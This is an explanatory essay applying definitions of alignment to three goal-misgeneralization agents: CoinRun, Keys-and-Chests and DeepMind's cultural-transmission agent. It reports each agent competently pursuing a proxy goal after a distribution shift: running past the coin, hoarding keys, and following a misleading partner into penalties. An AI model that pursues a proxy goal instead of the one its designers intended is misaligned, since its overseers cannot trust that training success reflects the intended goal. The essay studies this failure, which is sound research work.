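# Are the CoinRun, Keys-and-Chests and Cultural-Transmission Agents Aligned? Verdicts under Output-Based, Dispositional and Motivational Definitions

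## Training, goals and the question of what counts as aligned

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do, or to aim at, what people intend. Researchers disagree about which of the two it is. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda for the field, notes that the literature has many definitions of alignment, some of them incompatible.

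Three small game-playing agents did what their designers wanted in training, but skilfully did something else when the setting changed. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin it should have collected, the Keys-and-Chests agent gathered keys it had no use for, and the Cultural-Transmission agent followed a guide that misled it. The facts of each case are fairly clear, but whether the agents are misaligned is much less clear, because the answer depends on which definition of alignment is used.

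### Training by reward

Designers trained all three agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from scores for what it does. The program, here a neural network, observes its situation and picks an action, such as jumping or stepping left. Its rule for choosing an action from what it observes is its policy. A second, much simpler program, the reward function, gives a numerical score to what happens. In CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level full of enemies and obstacles, the reward function gives 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else.

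The policy starts out roughly random, and training repeatedly adjusts it to make behaviour that brought in more reward more likely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a search through the space of possible policies for one that maximizes expected reward. This reward is usually a discounted sum, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The discount makes a late reward worth less than the same reward early, so an agent that finishes a task slowly scores lower than one that finishes it quickly.

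An agent that practised on a single level could succeed by memorizing a sequence of button presses, so designers have a program generate levels with a new layout each time. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used a suite of such games to build the coin and key experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. When Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the coin experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, they set aside just under 100 million generated levels for training.

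After training, researchers test the agent on levels it has not seen. If the generator keeps its old settings, a good agent should behave much as before. In the experiments on these three agents, the researchers changed the settings by moving the coin, altering the balance of keys and chests, or replacing the guide. A distribution shift is a change of this sort between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets in testing or use.

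### How a correct reward can leave the goal open

The intended goal is what the designers wanted the agent to achieve. Even a reward function that matches that goal exactly may not determine which goal the trained policy will act on, because training scores only what the policy does in the training levels.

Shah and colleagues give an example that involves neither a game nor a neural network. Alice wants a program to book her flights, and teaches it by showing it flights she chose in the past. The program scores every flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and searches for weights that reproduce her choices. Alice likes to pay less, strongly prefers non-stop flights and dislikes flying at night, so her real weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flying. But in both of the choices she showed the program, she took the only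 non-stop flight, although it flew at night and was not the cheapest. Weights of +1, −5 and +2, which would fit someone who enjoys expensive night flights, predict those choices just as well.

The table works out the scores for one of the two past choices, and then for a new choice invented for illustration.

| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Past: non-stop, night, cost 7 (Alice's choice) | −10 | 9 |
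| Past: one stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| Past: one stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |
| New: non-stop, day, cost 4 | −4 | 4 |
| New: non-stop, night, cost 8 | −11 | 10 |

Both sets of weights rank Alice's past choice first. On the new list they rank different flights first, and a program using the second set books her the expensive night flight. In Shah and colleagues' test case, the program also picks the worst flight by Alice's real preferences. Alice's examples were all correct, but they did not include the comparison that would have distinguished the two sets of weights.

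The same thing happens with rewards. A proxy goal differs from the intended goal but yields good behaviour in training because the two go together there. In CoinRun's training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "run to the right-hand end" was a proxy for "collect the coin". *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) quantifies the risk. Roughly, a distinguishing level is one where the two goals lead to different behaviour, so that an agent can do perfectly by the proxy and badly by the intended goal. Suppose the total reward in a level runs from 0 to 1, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so on average it falls short of the best policy by at most $\alpha$.

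In practice, training only finds a policy within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best one. If $\alpha$ is no bigger than $\varepsilon$, training can therefore end with the proxy-following policy. For example, if one training level in a thousand is distinguishing ($\alpha = 0.001$) and the margin is one per cent ($\varepsilon = 0.01$), the policy is well within the margin. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so $\alpha$ was in effect zero. If most test levels are distinguishing, a fraction $\beta$ of them, and the same policy loses more than $C$ on each, it falls short of the best policy by more than $\beta C$.

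This proves that training can produce a proxy-following policy, but it doesn't show how likely that is. Shah and colleagues point out that the resulting policy depends on chance, such as the network's random starting values, and on the inductive biases of the network and the training method, meaning their built-in lean towards some rules over others. Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal, either because the proxy rests on simpler features or because the agent achieves it more often. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who mostly care about things like food and love.

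### Goal misgeneralization, incompetence and bad rewards

The three agents are examples of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent after a distribution shift but acts as if it pursued a goal other than the intended one. The definition includes the words "as if" because, as Shah and colleagues state, it does not require the network to represent a goal, let alone have a desire. The formal definitions are more complex, but this informal one is enough to distinguish these cases from two others that look similar.

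The cultural-transmission agent navigates a 3D world of obstacles and coloured spheres. It has to visit the spheres in a particular order, which it does not know at the start, and in training a partner bot often showed it the way. Shah and colleagues describe two ways to make this agent fail. If they flip its view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map and does nothing coherent, which is plain incompetence. If they leave its view alone and swap the partner for an anti-expert, a scripted bot that always visits a wrong sphere next, the agent steers neatly round the obstacles and follows the bot from one penalty to the next, even though its observations include its past reward.

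Only the second failure is goal misgeneralization. The flipped agent has lost its abilities, and no goal explains its behavior. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues produce a similar capability failure in CoinRun by changing the contrast of the agent's input image.

The competent failure also earns less reward. In the sphere world, an agent that stands still or moves at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, while the agent that follows the anti-expert ends well below zero. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, make the same distinction more generally, between harms from misdirected competence and harms from incompetence. They also describe a usage of "aligned" that ignores this distinction, which they call Task Reliability. Under this usage, a system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the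 most competent ones possible. They do not discuss the flipped agent, but by this definition it would be misaligned, and so would every agent that is merely bad at its game.

A badly specified reward can also be mistaken for goal misgeneralization. In that case, the designers reward the wrong thing and get it. Bengio and colleagues retell the apocryphal story of a nail factory that was given a quota for the number of nails and did very well by that measure by making heaps of tiny, useless ones. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two problems by how the agent scores on the reward that trained it. Unintended behaviour scores high if the reward was misspecified, but poorly if the agent's goal has misgeneralized. Researchers can check this by keeping the reward function running in the changed levels, where an agent that runs past the coin gets no reward for doing so.

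The reward rules in these three games are short enough to leave little room for error. Bengio and colleagues count the CoinRun goal as correctly specified because the agent gets a reward if and only if it collects the coin. In Keys-and-Chests, the agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and in the Cultural-Transmission game it gets a reward or a penalty depending on whether the next sphere is the right one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that in practice a reward function may be wrong in just those rare situations where the proxy and the intended goal diverge. That is a fair worry about a household robot or a chatbot, but it applies much less to games with such short rules.

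This is very convenient for a question about definitions, because nobody can explain the behaviour away by saying that the designers asked for the wrong thing. One can still blame them for training the agent on too narrow a range of levels, and that may well be right, but it only explains how the agent came to be as it is and leaves open whether such an agent is aligned.

### Aligned with what, and in what sense

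Jha and colleagues observe that alignment is a relation, so anyone who uses the word must say what has to match and what it has to match. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) repeats a standard list of candidates for the second: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. For the three agents, it is the designers' intended goal, not human values in general, that has to be matched. The agents are meant to collect the coin, open the chests and visit the spheres in the right order, respectively. Missing a coin in a game harms no one, and an agent could be perfectly aligned in this narrow sense with a designer whose aims were dreadful.

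Fixing the target this way also deals with a difficulty that Großmann raises. If nobody specifies the intention beforehand, almost any bad result can later be called "unintended", and "misalignment" comes to mean whatever went wrong. In these games, the designers wrote their intention into the reward function before the test began.

That leaves what it is about the agent that has to match, and here the definitions fall into three families.

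On an output-based definition, an agent is aligned if what it does or brings about is acceptable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that much current safety research uses a similar working definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's frontier systems have.

On a dispositional definition, an agent is aligned if it would act as intended across a stated range of circumstances, including ones it never meets. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, defends a demanding version for language models, which also requires the model to keep behaving well when incentives change and to do so for the right reasons.

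Under a motivational definition, an agent is aligned if it pursues the right goal, even if it does so badly. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a system "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what we want it to do.

An agent could count as aligned under one of these definitions but not another. A CoinRun agent that only plays the kind of level it trained on reaches coin after coin, and its outputs give no cause for complaint. But as Zare stresses, outputs under a sample of conditions do not reveal which disposition produced them, and this agent would behave the same way on those levels whether it had learned to seek coins or to run right. Moving the coin can show which it learned. However, no experiment can settle whether its behavior with a moved coin should count against an agent that will never meet one, and two people who accept every measurement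 could still disagree about that.

The researchers who trained and tested the agents gave only some of the possible verdicts, so many of the rest have to come from applying a definition literally to the recorded behaviour. When verdicts on the same agent differ, the question is how much of the difference would disappear with more evidence, such as evidence about the network's internals, and how much would remain because people mean different things by "aligned".

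## What the three agents were trained to do and what they did

The same group of researchers built the CoinRun and Keys-and-Chests agents, using the same kind of network and training method. The Cultural-Transmission agent, from a different laboratory, is larger, has a memory, and shares its world with a partner. The researchers adjusted all three networks only on training levels, so nothing that happened in a test could retrain the agents.

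### CoinRun

The CoinRun character starts at the left of a level. Touching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the level. There is no separate penalty for dying, but a character that dies misses the reward. In the training levels, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

The network receives the game as a picture. Its first layers pick out visual patterns and pass the result to two smaller parts, the actor and the critic. The actor chooses the next action, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. If an action leads to more reward than the critic's estimate, training makes the actor more likely to choose it in similar situations, and less likely if it leads to less. This widely used method is called proximal policy optimization. After training, the actor's output alone determines what the character does.

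Langosco and colleagues removed the memory from an existing network design and gave the network one frame at a time, so each action depends only on the current frame. The agent cannot recall a coin it passed ten steps ago. It also doesn't receive its reward as an input, so if it runs past the coin and earns nothing, the missing reward cannot affect what it does next.

The agent trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The discount factor was 0.999 per step, so a coin it reached after 200 steps counted as a reward of about 8.2 instead of 10.

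For the test, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place that the character could reach and changed nothing else. The agent still got past the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. The same behavior appeared in agents from several training runs with different random starting values.

The agent did collect some of the coins. A randomly placed coin sometimes lies on the route to the right-hand end, and a character that ignores coins will still run into it, so the researchers also measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. An agent heading for the wall would also have looked like one running right, because all the training levels ended in a tall wall. Langosco and colleagues tested that possibility separately with a wall that the character could pass through.

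A replication by Shah and colleagues makes it unlikely that the result depends on the missing memory or on the number of levels. They used a different training algorithm, a network with a memory and about a thousand times as many levels. They trained the network ten times from different random starts, kept the best-scoring version from each run and tested each one on 1,000 episodes (complete plays of the game). These agents also ran to the end of the level and typically ignored the coin when it was in the middle.

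### Keys and chests

Matthew Barnett proposed the second game in a 2019 post on the AI Alignment Forum. Langosco and colleagues built it by adapting Heist, a maze game from the same suite as CoinRun. The maze contains keys, which the agent collects by reaching them, and chests, which it opens by reaching them with a key. Opening a chest uses up one key. The agent earns a reward for every chest it opens and nothing for collecting keys.

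Keys-and-Chests used the same network, number of levels and length of training as CoinRun. The game shows the keys the agent is holding as a row of icons in the top right corner of the screen. The network has no memory, so it can detect a held key only from these icons.

The Keys-and-Chests training levels had twice as many chests as keys. Each key opens one chest, so the agent could open only half the chests and needed every key to do so. Collecting keys was therefore a good strategy, but an agent that collected them and never opened a chest would have earned nothing, so training did teach this agent to open chests. In CoinRun, by contrast, running to the right was enough to earn the full reward in every training level.

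In the test levels there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent needed only one key per chest, but it went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Langosco and colleagues summarize its behavioural objective, the goal that its behaviour suggests, as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that keys were an easy proxy because keys gave the agent something to aim at more often than chests did.

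Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the key icons in its own inventory display, with one or more chests still shut. The icons are not in the maze, so it could never reach them. In training it probably seldom held spare keys for long, because there was nearly always a chest to open. A screen with several icons and few chests would then have been unfamiliar, which may explain the behaviour, but Langosco and colleagues did not test this.

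The two kinds of behaviour reduce the agent's reward by different amounts. A detour to fetch spare keys delays the reward for the last chest. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, a delay of 100 steps reduces that reward by about 10 per cent. An agent that chases icons until the episode ends loses the reward altogether.

Langosco and colleagues do not report how often either happened. They plot the average return (the total reward per episode) over training, and it is much lower on the test levels than on the training levels. Interpreting this gap requires knowing whether the agent could have earned as much on the test levels. The most chests it can open is the number of keys or the number of chests, whichever is smaller, but the paper gives only the ratio between them. The table uses invented numbers to show three ways of reversing the ratio.

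| What stays the same | Training level | Most chests it can open | Test level | Most chests it can open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of objects | 3 keys, 6 chests | 3 | 6 keys, 3 chests | 3 |
| Number of chests | 3 keys, 6 chests | 3 | 12 keys, 6 chests | 6 |
| Number of keys | 6 keys, 12 chests | 6 | 6 keys, 3 chests | 3 |

If the total number of objects stayed the same, the two returns are comparable and the drop reflects the agent's play. If the number of chests stayed the same, a perfect player would have earned twice as much in the test, so the drop understates the problem. If the number of keys stayed the same, even a perfect player's return would have halved. The curves therefore cannot show how badly the agent did, and the case rests mainly on the researchers' description of its behavior.

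### Cultural transmission: the game and the training

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), by Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, describes the third agent, MEDAL-ADR, which is named after the components of its training. The researchers wanted an agent that could watch someone do a task, learn how to do it, and continue after the demonstrator had left. Psychologists call this passing on of knowledge cultural transmission.

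The game takes place in a square, bumpy world with obstacles that a player must walk round, jump over or crouch under. Its coloured spheres have a hidden order, which forms a loop and changes from game to game. A player gets +1 for entering the correct next sphere and −1 for entering a wrong one. The first sphere it enters always gives +1, and re-entering the sphere it has just left gives 0. After a mistake, the wrongly entered sphere counts as a new starting point. Following the loop in either direction gives the same reward.

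With $n$ spheres there are $(n-1)!$ possible loops, counting the two directions separately, and two of them pay. A random guess at the whole order is therefore right with probability

$$\frac{2}{(n-1)!}$$

which is one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five.

The cultural-transmission agent senses the world through a grid of 14 by 14 rays. Each ray returns the kind of object it hits, the distance and, for a sphere, the colour. The network also receives the reward from the previous step and has a memory that carries information from one step to the next. The CoinRun agent lacks both the reward input and the memory, which an agent would need to notice that a guide is leading it wrong.

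The cultural-transmission agent trained with a scripted bot that knew the correct order. At each step, the bot had a small chance of disappearing if it was visible or returning if it was hidden, a technique the designers call expert dropout. It disappeared or returned 2 to 40 times on average in each 1,800-step episode, depending on the setting. While the bot was hidden, the agent could earn reward only by remembering the order or working it out.

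The agent earned no reward for staying near the bot. But training included a second objective, which the designers call an attention loss. It trained the network to predict, from its memory, where the bot was relative to the agent. When the designers left this objective out, the agent scored zero even with the bot present, because it treated the bot as background noise.

As the agent improved, the training program made the tasks harder, with larger worlds, more obstacles and changes in the bot's speed and dropout. It decided when to do so by measuring how much the agent gained from its partner:

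$$CT = \frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}} - 2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}$$

Here $E$ is the partner's own score. The three $A$ terms are the agent's scores with the partner present throughout ($A_{\text{full}}$), for only the first half of the episode ($A_{\text{half}}$) and not at all ($A_{\text{solo}}$). An agent that makes no use of its partner gets about 0. One that follows perfectly but scores nothing without the partner has $A_{\text{full}} = E$, $A_{\text{half}} = E/2$ and $A_{\text{solo}} = 0$, which gives 0.75. One that follows perfectly and remembers the whole order after the partner leaves gets 1. The program widened the range of tasks when this measure rose above 0.85 and narrowed it when the measure fell below 0.75.

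This rule also kept the agent from learning to do without the bot. In an earlier experiment, the designers had trained a simpler agent on four spheres in a small, flat, empty world, without adjusting the tasks. That agent learned first to follow the bot, then to remember the order, and finally to find the order by itself. When the designers let the program enlarge the world as the agent improved, the agent never reached the last stage. They write that they kept the tasks hard enough for learning from the partner to remain better than independence, and that they avoided the last stage for expediency.

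The goal of the game was to visit the spheres in the right order, and MEDAL-ADR's reward depended only on that order. But its designers had set out to produce an agent that could copy a partner, and they chose its tasks to keep copying worthwhile. This complicates any claim about what they wanted from it.

The full training run lasted more than 300 hours at about four million steps an hour, or over a billion steps. The agent is rewarded for completing a loop in either direction, so the designers could check whether it copied the bot's direction. Over 1,000 trials, it did so in every loop it completed. It also kept scoring well for some time after the bot had left. Although it had never trained with a bot whose movements were noisy, it could learn and remember the order with up to 30 per cent noise, and could still follow the bot successfully at 50 per cent.

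### Cultural transmission: partners that go wrong

A clumsy partner still heads for the right spheres, but the designers also tried partners that headed for the wrong ones. They show one episode for each of two such partners. In the first, the bot visited the spheres correctly for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong route, and the agent kept following it. In the second, the bot showed a wrong route for the first half of the episode and then left, and the agent continued along that route alone.

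The second episode shows that the agent does not only follow the bot but can also act on what the bot showed it earlier, whether that was right or wrong. The designers could not tell whether it remembers a path through the world or the order of the colours. They suggest moving the spheres when the bot leaves to find out which.

Shah and colleagues then tested the same agent more systematically. They kept its partner in view for the whole episode and used three kinds of bot as partners: the usual expert, one that moved at random, and the anti-expert. The agent played with each bot in 100 generated worlds, each with obstacles and five spheres. The worlds were 32 by 32 metres, larger than any in the agent's training, but all three bots faced the same conditions, so size cannot explain why the agent did much worse with one of them.

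The agent kept following the anti-expert and scored far below a random policy. The first sphere gives +1 and each later one −1, so ten visits behind the anti-expert score 1 − 9 = −8.

Shah and colleagues would have liked the agent to follow the anti-expert at first, notice the penalty at the second sphere, and start to explore. They add that the agent should in principle be able to realize easily that it is visiting the wrong places, because it receives its past reward as an input.

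With five spheres, this is even easier in principle. The spheres form ten pairs, of which five are neighbours in the hidden loop and five are not. From a new starting point, a move to either neighbour is correct. A follower of the anti-expert is always at a new starting point, because every sphere after its first was a mistake. If the anti-expert tours all five spheres and returns to where it began, the follower takes a penalty for each of the five wrong pairs. The remaining five pairs make up the correct loop, so anyone who remembered the penalties could work it out from one wrong tour.

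The agent's training did not require this kind of reasoning. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* calls the behaviour objective misgeneralization, an earlier name for goal misgeneralization, and describes it as unsurprising because the agent had trained only with near-perfect experts. The designers expect that training with a mixture of partners, including noisy ones and ones with other aims, would teach an agent to choose whom to copy, but they did not train such an agent.

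Shah and colleagues stress that they found this failure "in the wild". The DeepMind team built MEDAL-ADR to study imitation, and its response to bad partners was discovered afterwards. Langosco and colleagues, by contrast, designed the training levels for their two games so that a proxy would work in training and fail in the test. Their experiments show that such failures can happen, but provide little evidence of how often they would happen by accident.

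### Cultural transmission: no partner at all

An anti-expert never shows the correct order, so an agent paired with one can only find it by trial and error. If MEDAL-ADR cannot find the order alone, its failure to find it beside an anti-expert may partly reflect a lack of skill.

There is little direct evidence that the cultural-transmission agent cannot solve the task alone. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* draws this conclusion from a plot of one episode in which the bot never appears, and it gives no average score for episodes without the bot.

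The formula for the agent's gain from its partner does allow a rough estimate, though the designers do not make it themselves. Rearranged, it becomes

$$\frac{A_{\text{solo}}}{E} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{A_{\text{full}}}{E} + \frac{A_{\text{half}}}{E}\right) - CT$$

If the agent never outscores its partner, the first term on the right is at most 1, so the agent playing alone scores at most $1 - CT$ of what its partner scores. During training, on games with five spheres, $CT$ stayed between 0.75 and 0.85, so the limit was 15 to 25 per cent of the bot's score. In a separate test with four spheres in empty worlds, where recordings of a human player replaced the bot, $CT$ reached 0.85, which puts the limit at 15 per cent of the human's score.

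These limits hold only if the agent does not outscore its partner. It might do so slightly, because the bot walks through the centre of each sphere when touching the edge is enough to score. If the agent beat its partner by a tenth in both conditions, the limits would rise by ten percentage points, to between 25 and 35 per cent in training. In unfamiliar worlds, the measure was lower with five spheres than with four, so the limit for five is looser as well. Still, both the estimate and the single episode indicate that the agent is poor at finding the order by itself.

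Two other results don't answer this question, though they can seem to. In the first, an agent trained without any partner scored zero because it lost points for wrong guesses and learned to avoid the spheres altogether. The second comes from the simpler agent. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the work, describes how that agent tests guesses about the order, settles on the correct loop and then runs it more efficiently than its bot does. It had only four spheres in a small, empty world. Its success shows that a network of this general kind can learn to find the order, but MEDAL-ADR's designers arranged its training to keep that skill from developing.

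Even if MEDAL-ADR had stopped following the anti-expert after its first penalty, it might have earned little. Poor exploration can explain why it did not reach a high score, but not why it scored far below zero, because it could have avoided most of the penalties by standing still.

The table sets the three cases side by side.

| | CoinRun | Keys and chests | Cultural transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
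| Intended goal | Collect the coin | Open chests | Visit the spheres in the right order |
| Reward | 10 for the coin, otherwise 0 | A reward for each chest, which uses up a key | +1 for the correct next sphere, −1 for a wrong one |
| Input to the network | Current picture | Current picture, including the key icons | Ray sensor and previous reward |
| Memory | None, though the replication had one | None | Yes |
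| Training | 100,000 levels, coin always at the right-hand end | 100,000 levels, twice as many chests as keys | Over 300 hours with a reliable partner that came and went |
| Change in the test | Coin in a random place | Twice as many keys as chests | Partner always present and always wrong |
| Behaviour in the test | Mostly ran past the coin to the end | Gathered all the keys before opening the last chest, and sometimes chased the icons | Kept following the partner despite the penalties |
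| Evidence | Several training runs, and a replication with ten | Description and return curves, no failure rate | 100 worlds per partner, score far below a random policy |
| Origin of the failure | Researchers set it up | Researchers set it up | Designers found it in an agent built for another purpose |

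## Judging by outputs

Anyone who applies an output-based definition, which counts an agent as aligned if what it does or brings about is acceptable, has to choose which outputs count and what standard they must meet. A formula makes both choices explicit. Let $D$ be the set of episodes that count, $m(e)$ a score for what happened in episode $e$, and $c$ a pass mark. Relative to those choices, the agent is aligned if

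$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{e \in D} m(e) \ge c$$

For example, $m$ could be 1 when the CoinRun agent gets the coin and 0 when it doesn't. The agent can then miss one coin in ten and still pass if the pass mark is 0.9, but a single miss fails it if the pass mark is 1. $D$ contains only episodes that took place, so what the agent would have done in a level it never played doesn't affect the verdict.

The set $D$ could hold a single episode, all of training or all of a test. "All of training" is ambiguous because it could include the early episodes, when the three policies were roughly random and played badly. An agent's training record here means how the finished policy plays the kind of level it trained on.

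Pooling training and test results can hide a failure. Suppose a CoinRun agent trains for 200 million steps, in episodes of 200 steps each, and gets the coin in all one million episodes. If it then misses the coin in all 1,000 test levels, its pooled success rate is still 99.9 per cent.

Writers often don't state these choices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an early version of a chatbot that occasionally threatened its users, and calls it misaligned "in the sense that it produced outputs no one intended". By that usage, a few bad conversations are enough to make a system misaligned. But the same passage defines misalignment as a propensity to behave against people's intentions, which is a disposition.

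### Reward, task and harm

The easiest standard to apply is the reward the agent earned, since the reward function already calculates it, but this standard also needs a pass mark. Task Reliability is the usage in which any shortfall from the most competent output counts as misalignment, so its pass mark is the best possible score. Jha and colleagues treat a common way of talking about language models as a special case of this usage. Their example is OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which called models misaligned with their users because they could give untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers.

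A task standard requires the agent to achieve what people want, regardless of the reward function. Contributors to an AI Alignment Forum thread, *What term do people use for the definition of alignment*, call this outcome alignment. One explains it as the AI's causal effects matching what is good. Another asks whether the term means achieving what a person wants the AI to do or achieving the person's true goals, and someone replies that it covers only the first.

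Langosco and colleagues trained the CoinRun agent to collect the coin, but their wider goal was to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, and an agent that ran past the coin served that goal well. If outcome alignment meant achieving the designers' wider goals, the agent would count as aligned because it failed to collect the coin. The verdicts below are therefore based on what the designers wanted the agent to do.

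In 2020, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a harm standard called impact alignment. An agent is impact aligned with humans if it takes no actions that we would judge to be bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. Running past the coin is bad play, so someone who takes "bad" broadly could call the CoinRun agent misaligned, but nobody would call it dangerous. The definition also leaves open whether actions the agent would take but hasn't count against it. Counting them would make impact alignment a dispositional definition, so only actual actions count in this section, and only those that hurt someone or damage something outside the game.

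In *AI alignment*, a wiki article on LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky defines the research field by its outcomes, as the study of how to build advanced machine intelligences that have good effects on the world once they are running. He describes "good" and "advanced" as placeholders for ideas still under debate. This defines a research topic, and a maze-playing network is not an advanced agent in anyone's sense, so the definition does not directly settle whether the three agents are aligned.

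An agent can meet the task standard and fail the harm standard. Jha and colleagues describe a usage they call Social Judiciousness, under which a system is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society. A recommender system that maximizes clicks may do exactly what its designers want and still contribute to addiction or polarization. The CoinRun agent is the opposite case, since it fails the task in its test levels but harms nobody.

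A harm standard also needs something to compare the outcome with. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose the value that people would get if they deployed no agent. They call this baseline value, and they call performance below it detrimental. They reject the best possible performance as the comparison because an agent can fall well short of it and still do good. Detrimental performance isn't necessarily catastrophic, since a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the baseline.

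### Verdicts on the training and test records

Langosco et al. and Shah et al. report low rewards and unwanted behaviour, but they do not apply these definitions to their agents. The verdicts here come from applying the definitions to their results.

In training, all three agents pass by all of these standards. The CoinRun agent reaches the coin, the Keys-and-Chests agent opens chests, and the Cultural-Transmission agent, following the expert, usually visits the spheres correctly on its first try. Only a pass mark of 1 would change this, since it would count as a failure any episode in which an agent falls short. Langosco and colleagues counted such episodes for CoinRun agents, which were those where the agent died or got stuck on ordinary levels.

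The test records divide the agents.

| Standard | CoinRun | Keys and chests | Cultural transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward earned | Fails | Depends on the discount and the pass mark | Fails, with a total below zero |
| Task completed | Fails, apart from lucky episodes | Passes if it opens every chest, fails if it chases the icons instead | Fails |
| Nobody harmed | Passes | Passes | Passes |
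| No worse than having no agent | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The last row applies the baseline of Marklund and colleagues, using the game's reward as the measure of value. A level with no agent earns 0. CoinRun and Keys-and-Chests have no negative rewards, so an agent cannot score below 0 in either. The sphere world has penalties, and the agent that follows the anti-expert incurs them repeatedly, so it is the only one of the three that does worse than no agent.

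By this measure the agent's performance is detrimental, but calling it catastrophic would be an exaggeration. Marklund and colleagues measure how catastrophic an agent is by how much it undoes existing benefits, such as those of past human work, and a newly generated world of spheres has hardly any to undo.

The row of passes for harm is weak evidence about the agents. Langosco and colleagues warn that an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. CoinRun has no such states, since the worst possible result is a score of 0. The agent passes because of its environment, and a machine that could break things might fail the same standard if it also ignored what it was supposed to fetch.

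### Keys, chests and the price of delay

The Keys-and-Chests agent is the hardest to judge, because collecting spare keys delays its reward but doesn't necessarily reduce the total. Langosco and colleagues observe that collecting all the keys adds nothing to the episode's reward and would lower the discounted return.

An invented level shows by how much. It has 5 chests and 10 keys, each chest is worth 1, and the discount is the 0.999 per step that Langosco and colleagues used. An efficient player opens a chest every 20 steps, at steps 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, which is worth

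$$0.999^{20} + 0.999^{40} + 0.999^{60} + 0.999^{80} + 0.999^{100} \approx 4.71$$

Another player gathers every key first and opens the chests at steps 120, 140, 160, 180 and 200:

$$0.999^{120} + 0.999^{140} + 0.999^{160} + 0.999^{180} + 0.999^{200} \approx 4.26$$

The delay multiplies every term by $0.999^{100}$, or about 0.905, so the second player loses 9.5 per cent. Without discounting, both players earn exactly 5.

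The real agent sometimes visited chests along the way, so it may have lost less than this. The table also includes a player that leaves only the last chest unopened until it has every key, and another that opens four chests and then spends the rest of the episode chasing the key icons on its display.

| Play | Chests opened | Undiscounted reward | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens chests at steps 20 to 100 | 5 | 5 | 4.71 |
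| Opens four by step 80, gathers every key, opens the last at step 200 | 5 | 5 | 4.62 |
| Gathers every key, then opens chests at steps 120 to 200 | 5 | 5 | 4.26 |
| Opens four by step 80, then chases the icons | 4 | 4 | 3.81 |

Every player except the icon-chaser passes the task standard. The result is the same for undiscounted reward if the pass mark is the full 5. With discounted reward, the player that gathers every key first gets just over 90 per cent of the efficient player's score, so it passes at a mark of 90 per cent but not at 95.

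People could disagree about whether the discount belongs in the standard. It is a setting of the training method, and Langosco and colleagues list it beside the learning rate. Had they chosen 0.99, a delay of 100 steps would have reduced the reward by 63 per cent instead of 9.5, although the agent's moves in the maze would look the same. Whether the discount should count depends on whether the designers only wanted the chests open, or wanted them open soon and used the discount to express this.

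The choice also affects whether the detour counts as goal misgeneralization, because Langosco and colleagues' formal definition requires low test reward. An agent that gathers every key and then opens every chest gets the maximum undiscounted reward. On that measure, only episodes with unopened chests fit the definition.

### A coin collected by accident

Suppose $D$ is a single CoinRun test episode in which the coin happens to lie on the agent's route. The agent then passes by every standard, since it earned the full reward, completed the task and harmed nobody. The wording of outcome alignment doesn't exclude the episode either, because the agent's running caused the coin to be collected, as the designers wanted. In the next level the coin is on a high platform and the agent runs underneath it, so the verdict is reversed even though the network hasn't changed.

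One can accept this if "aligned" describes single performances, just as a golfer whose sliced ball bounces off a tree into the hole has still made a hole in one. But people who call a system aligned are usually describing the system itself, and they expect the description to remain true for longer than one level.

Taking the whole test as $D$ reduces the problem but does not remove it, because lucky episodes still count, though only in proportion to how often they occur. If a fifth of the coins lay on the route, an agent that did not respond to coins would still succeed in at least 20 per cent of episodes. Langosco and colleagues' comparison with an invisible coin allows for this, but it concerns what an agent would have done if it could not see the coin, so a definition that relies on it no longer judges by outputs alone.

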